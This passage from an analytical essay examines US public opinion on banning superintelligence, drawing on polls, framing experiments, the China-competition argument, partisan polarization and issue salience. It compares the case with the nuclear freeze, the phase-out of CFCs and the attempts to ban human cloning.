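California's 2012 vote on labeling genetically modified food shows how far support for restricting a new technology can fall. In September, a poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favor and 25% against. Opponents, mostly food and seed companies, spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters, and the measure lost with 49% of the vote. Their advertisements focused on higher grocery bills and the measure's odd exemptions more than on food safety. In the threshold model, they raised the perceived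 cost of the policy and mostly left *p* unchanged. Opponents of strict AI rules have the money to do the same. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes such rules, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz.

In experiments, good news about AI has so far had only small effects on support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's benefits for the environment, read about its costs, or read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the good news improved people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points, and the bad news worsened it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies changed only about a fifth as much, falling 4.2 points after good news and rising 5.4 after bad. The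 4.2-point drop could be due to chance, though a version of the good news that credited a news outlet produced a clearer drop of 6 points. Support averaged 42 among people who read nothing, so those who read the good news still favored stricter rules.

Good news about AI seemed to raise support mainly for the products it described. It raised support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, but had no detectable effect on whether people expected AI to be good for humanity. Bad news lowered that expectation by 10.5 points. The difference may come from the texts, since the positive one described energy savings in buildings and the negative one described AI in general. If the pattern holds elsewhere, advertisements about AI in medicine would make people want medical AI without making them much less worried about superintelligence. But nobody in this experiment read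 both messages, and the question concerned environmental rules.

Battiston and colleagues came closer to testing competing messages, because one of their fictional politicians described both the benefits and the costs of AI. This balanced statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points, while the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7 and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. More than half of the warning's effect therefore remained when the same speaker also described the benefits. However, "intervene" can mean helping AI as well as restricting it, and the balanced statement also made people more favorable to tax credits for innovation.

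The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, who are the people a campaign for a ban depends on. In the AI Impacts survey's small test of extinction arguments, most people who saw counterarguments also lowered their estimates.

### The argument about China

Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. In the Associated Press-NORC Center's late September poll, slightly under half of US adults said competing with China was an extremely or very important aim for the government's approach to AI, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. These figures imply that at least a quarter of adults considered both aims highly important, and a ban by the United States alone could force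 them to choose between the two. A science teacher in Utah summarized the argument for competing as "they're doing it, so we have to do it" and rejected it.

The argument combines two claims. The first is that a ban would make the United States lose its lead, which raises *C_b*, the cost of the ban. More evidence of danger can offset this increase. In the threshold model, a person who put *p* at 60% narrowly preferred a ban to standards, with net benefits of 42 and 40. If they raise their estimate of *C_b* from 12 to 15, they switch to standards, but they switch back once *p* passes 65%.

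The second claim is that China would cause the catastrophe anyway, which lowers *b*, the share of the risk a ban would remove. More evidence of danger can't rebut this claim, but evidence that China would stop too might.

A treaty that binds both countries weakens both claims. This may be why most Americans favored a treaty against autonomous weapons even after hearing that enemies could gain an advantage. Campaigners might therefore keep more support by asking for an international agreement first. The Sanders-Casar bill would require the government to seek one, but would not delay the American ban until one is reached. No published experiment seems to have measured how much the China argument reduces support for banning superintelligence.

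### How the parties have moved apart

YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed near 45% among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise would add only about five points to the national figure, so national averages understate the change among liberals.

General unease about AI has followed a similar course. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI. The share of Democrats who felt this way rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, while the share of Republicans fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

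Rutgers University found that Democrats and Republicans had switched places in their confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in it. By summer 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely changed and stood at 46%, so the reversal is visible only when the results are split by party. The researchers used an opt-in sample, but the 23-point swing in the gap between the parties is too large to be sampling error.

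A late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center shows a wide gap in views on the speed of AI development. Labow (2026) breaks down the results by party in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Opinion in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers University, July–August) | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, July) | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
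| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The gap between the parties on the speed of AI development was ten points wider in September than in July, but different pollsters asked the two questions, so the gap may not have grown. The parties differ less about strict regulation than about how alarming AI is. They differ more about a ban than about regulation, since Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans in June to prefer a ban to no regulation.

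This divide is so new that some researchers missed it or were trying to explain its absence. Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern in October 2025, though its sample of 403 people could easily have been too small to detect a modest effect. Battiston and colleagues asked why AI had not polarized voters in the United States, Germany and Italy by late 2024. They offered participants a choice of optimistic, pessimistic and balanced petitions, and counted opinion as more polarized when more people chose either of the first two.

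Political speeches made people more moderate. Each statement mostly affected people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic and balanced statements made people 3 to 3.5 points less willing to sign any petition. The balanced petition collected 52% of the actual signatures. These results did not differ significantly by ideology or country. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from taking an extreme position on AI, especially while nobody knows who will gain and lose from it.

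That explanation fits 2024 better than 2026. The statements in the experiment also concerned jobs, and the fictional politicians belonged to no party. Voters can divide over an issue when they see their own party's leaders take a side, even if they find neither side's arguments persuasive.

### Trump's statements as cues

An elite cue is a signal from a leader that followers use to decide what to think. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested such cues in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), using policies on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to adopt whichever position the researchers told them he held. Most voters know little about superintelligence, so cues could matter a great deal.

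Trump's cues on AI have been mixed. Three weeks after his "hoax" remark in September 2026, he announced an AI task force, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A Republican who adopted all of these positions would accept some rules, oppose strong ones and worry about falling behind China.

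These statements can't explain the main shifts in opinion, because most of the shifts came before them. Democrats' concern had been rising since 2021, and Rutgers University finished its interviews six weeks before the "hoax" remark. The remark may have kept some conservatives from growing more worried that September, but they had feared extinction at least as much in 2023.

Which party holds the White House may matter more than anything the president says about AI. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. People seem to have been judging the governments more than their rules. In the September 2026 poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, not far below the 36%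 who approved of his overall performance in another fall poll. If views of AI depend partly on views of the president, they could shift again under the next president.

Some party disagreement could help campaigners, because voters can't reward a party for opposing superintelligence if both parties look the same to them. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In September, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. Only about half of the people who identify with a party thought their party was better equipped than the other to handle AI.

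Partisan disagreement makes a federal law harder to pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A ban supported by 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans could have majority support in the country and still lack the votes in Congress.

### Why most worried voters don't vote on AI

Jain reports that 25% of US voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. Since 27% in total thought extinction was likely, only about 2% of voters, or around 60 of the 3,008 people polled, both expected it and put AI in their top two. Most of the 6% who put AI in their top two therefore did not think extinction was likely. They may have been worried about jobs, children or data centers, or may have wanted more AI.

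People who say they expect human extinction may still care more about the price of groceries. Some of the 27% probably meant only that extinction was possible, and others may think it is a century away. People may also rank an issue low because they think they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when the Associated Press asked him about AI, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

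The share of people who call AI a priority depends on how many priorities the pollster lets them name. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October poll in which 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote. Its figures for five issues total more than 300%, so respondents named at least three on average. The article also cites a Gallup survey about data centers. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports what senior congressional staff expected to matter most to voters.

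| Question | Who answered | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are your top two issues? (Jain) | Registered voters, May–June | 6% | – |
| What are the most important issues in your vote? (EconoTimes) | Adults, October | 35% | Economy 85%, health care 69% |
| Is data-center construction extremely important to your vote? (EconoTimes) | Registered voters, October | 30% | Situation in Iran 47% |
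| What will be voters' top three issues? (Punchbowl News) | Senior congressional staff, April | 6% | Inflation 93%, economy 74% |

About four in ten voters in the November election named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

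The staff members' low figure matters because they advise the legislators who would vote on a ban. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in 2019 that senior congressional staff often misjudged what constituents wanted, but their guess about the importance of AI looks reasonable. A legislator who reads that 86% of adults support independent safety standards can believe the figure and still expect that voters won't punish inaction.

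A small group that cares strongly can also outweigh a majority that doesn't. Suppose 60 of 100 voters in a district favor a ban and 30 oppose it. If two of the supporters and five of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a legislator loses a net three votes by backing the ban. Supporters who would have voted for that legislator anyway add no pressure. This could become a larger problem for campaigners if fear of AI is concentrated among Democrats.

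Salience can rise quickly. In a discussion of Jain's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would raise it. Jain compared AI with abortion, saying that polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. The comparison has limits, because the ruling took away an existing right, while a ban on superintelligence would prevent a future harm. Jain's poll gives a hint that direct exposure matters, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. A nearby AI data center can also make AI matter to people. In a September poll, 72% of adults opposed having one in their community.

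### When majorities get their way

Policy often follows public opinion, but not reliably. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy matched opinion more often when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Overall concern about AI doesn't meet those conditions well, because it has been high since 2023 but has changed little, and few people rank AI as the most important issue.

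Martin Gilens and Page found a weaker connection between public opinion and policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. After Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, average citizens' views had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans wanted the same thing in most cases, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion counted but doesn't affect the 43% figure.

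State governments are not much more responsive. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with law on 39 policies and found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on salient issues.

Gun control shows how a policy can fail even when a very large majority supports it. In April 2013, months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A narrower proposal failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Gun owners who opposed it were more likely than most supporters to base their vote on the issue.

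The majority for banning advanced AI is smaller and less firm, since most of that support disappears when pollsters offer mandatory standards as an alternative. Politicians under pressure to act can therefore satisfy most of the people who were worried by adopting standards. A ballot measure would avoid part of the salience problem, because voters have to answer the question even if they care more about other issues. But the United States has no national referendums, and a ban in one state would leave companies free to build superintelligence in another.

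### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is the one most like the campaign against superintelligence. It began in 1980, when the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Americans could tell what the weapons could do without understanding missile technology, and about seven in ten supported a freeze. In June 1982, as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That November, nine states voted on freeze measures, and eight approved them.

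The push for a nuclear freeze came from the public, and most officials in Washington resisted it. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that fall. President Reagan opposed a freeze and won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many people who favored a freeze evidently cared more about other issues. Support also fell well below half when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union could cheat or would keep an advantage. Support for an AI ban would probably fall in the same way if voters came to think that China would cheat.

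*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, reached about 100 million Americans in November 1983. William Adams and colleagues polled people before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions, though the film is often described as a turning point. Most viewers already feared nuclear war. The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

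The freeze movement never got a freeze, but in 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. It probably made negotiation more attractive to Reagan when he was facing reelection, but Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also made a deal far easier.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Few people could have checked the chemistry, but most could understand that damage to the ozone layer would mean more skin cancer, and they could respond by buying a different deodorant. Sales of aerosol sprays fell before the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

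Public interest then faded, although companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. Scientists and officials led the next stage. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) how a small group of officials overcame opponents within the Reagan administration.

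Countries agreed to ban ozone-depleting chemicals without voters having to rank ozone above the economy. The ban was fairly cheap because companies could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries more time to comply, which reduced the fear that others would gain by refusing to join. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute that would give companies the same profits. AI built for narrow tasks could supply some of the benefits, but a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars has more reason to resist a ban than DuPont did.

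### Human cloning

Hardly anyone had thought about a law against cloning people until February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep named Dolly. The public knew little about cloning, and what it knew came partly from science fiction, but 88% of Americans told Gallup in 2001 that cloning humans was morally wrong. They disapproved without evidence that anyone had been harmed. There was no mass movement against cloning, and it was never among the issues that decided elections.

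Officials acted first. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks of the announcement, and 19 European countries signed a protocol against it in January 1998. In 2001, a court ruled that Britain's existing law did not cover embryos made by cloning. Within three weeks, Parliament outlawed placing such an embryo in a woman, while still allowing scientists to use cloned embryos in licensed research.

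The US Congress never passed a ban, although the public disapproved of human cloning just as much. The House voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for research. Many senators wanted to outlaw only cloning to produce children, because they hoped the research would lead to new treatments. Neither side had enough votes, and some opponents of research cloning refused to accept the narrower ban that nearly everyone supported. Several states passed their own bans.

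A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way. The Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw superintelligence and some less capable systems, possibly including products that companies already sell. Legislators who agree that nobody should build superintelligence could still disagree about banning those products, and no pollster has asked voters whether they would give them up.
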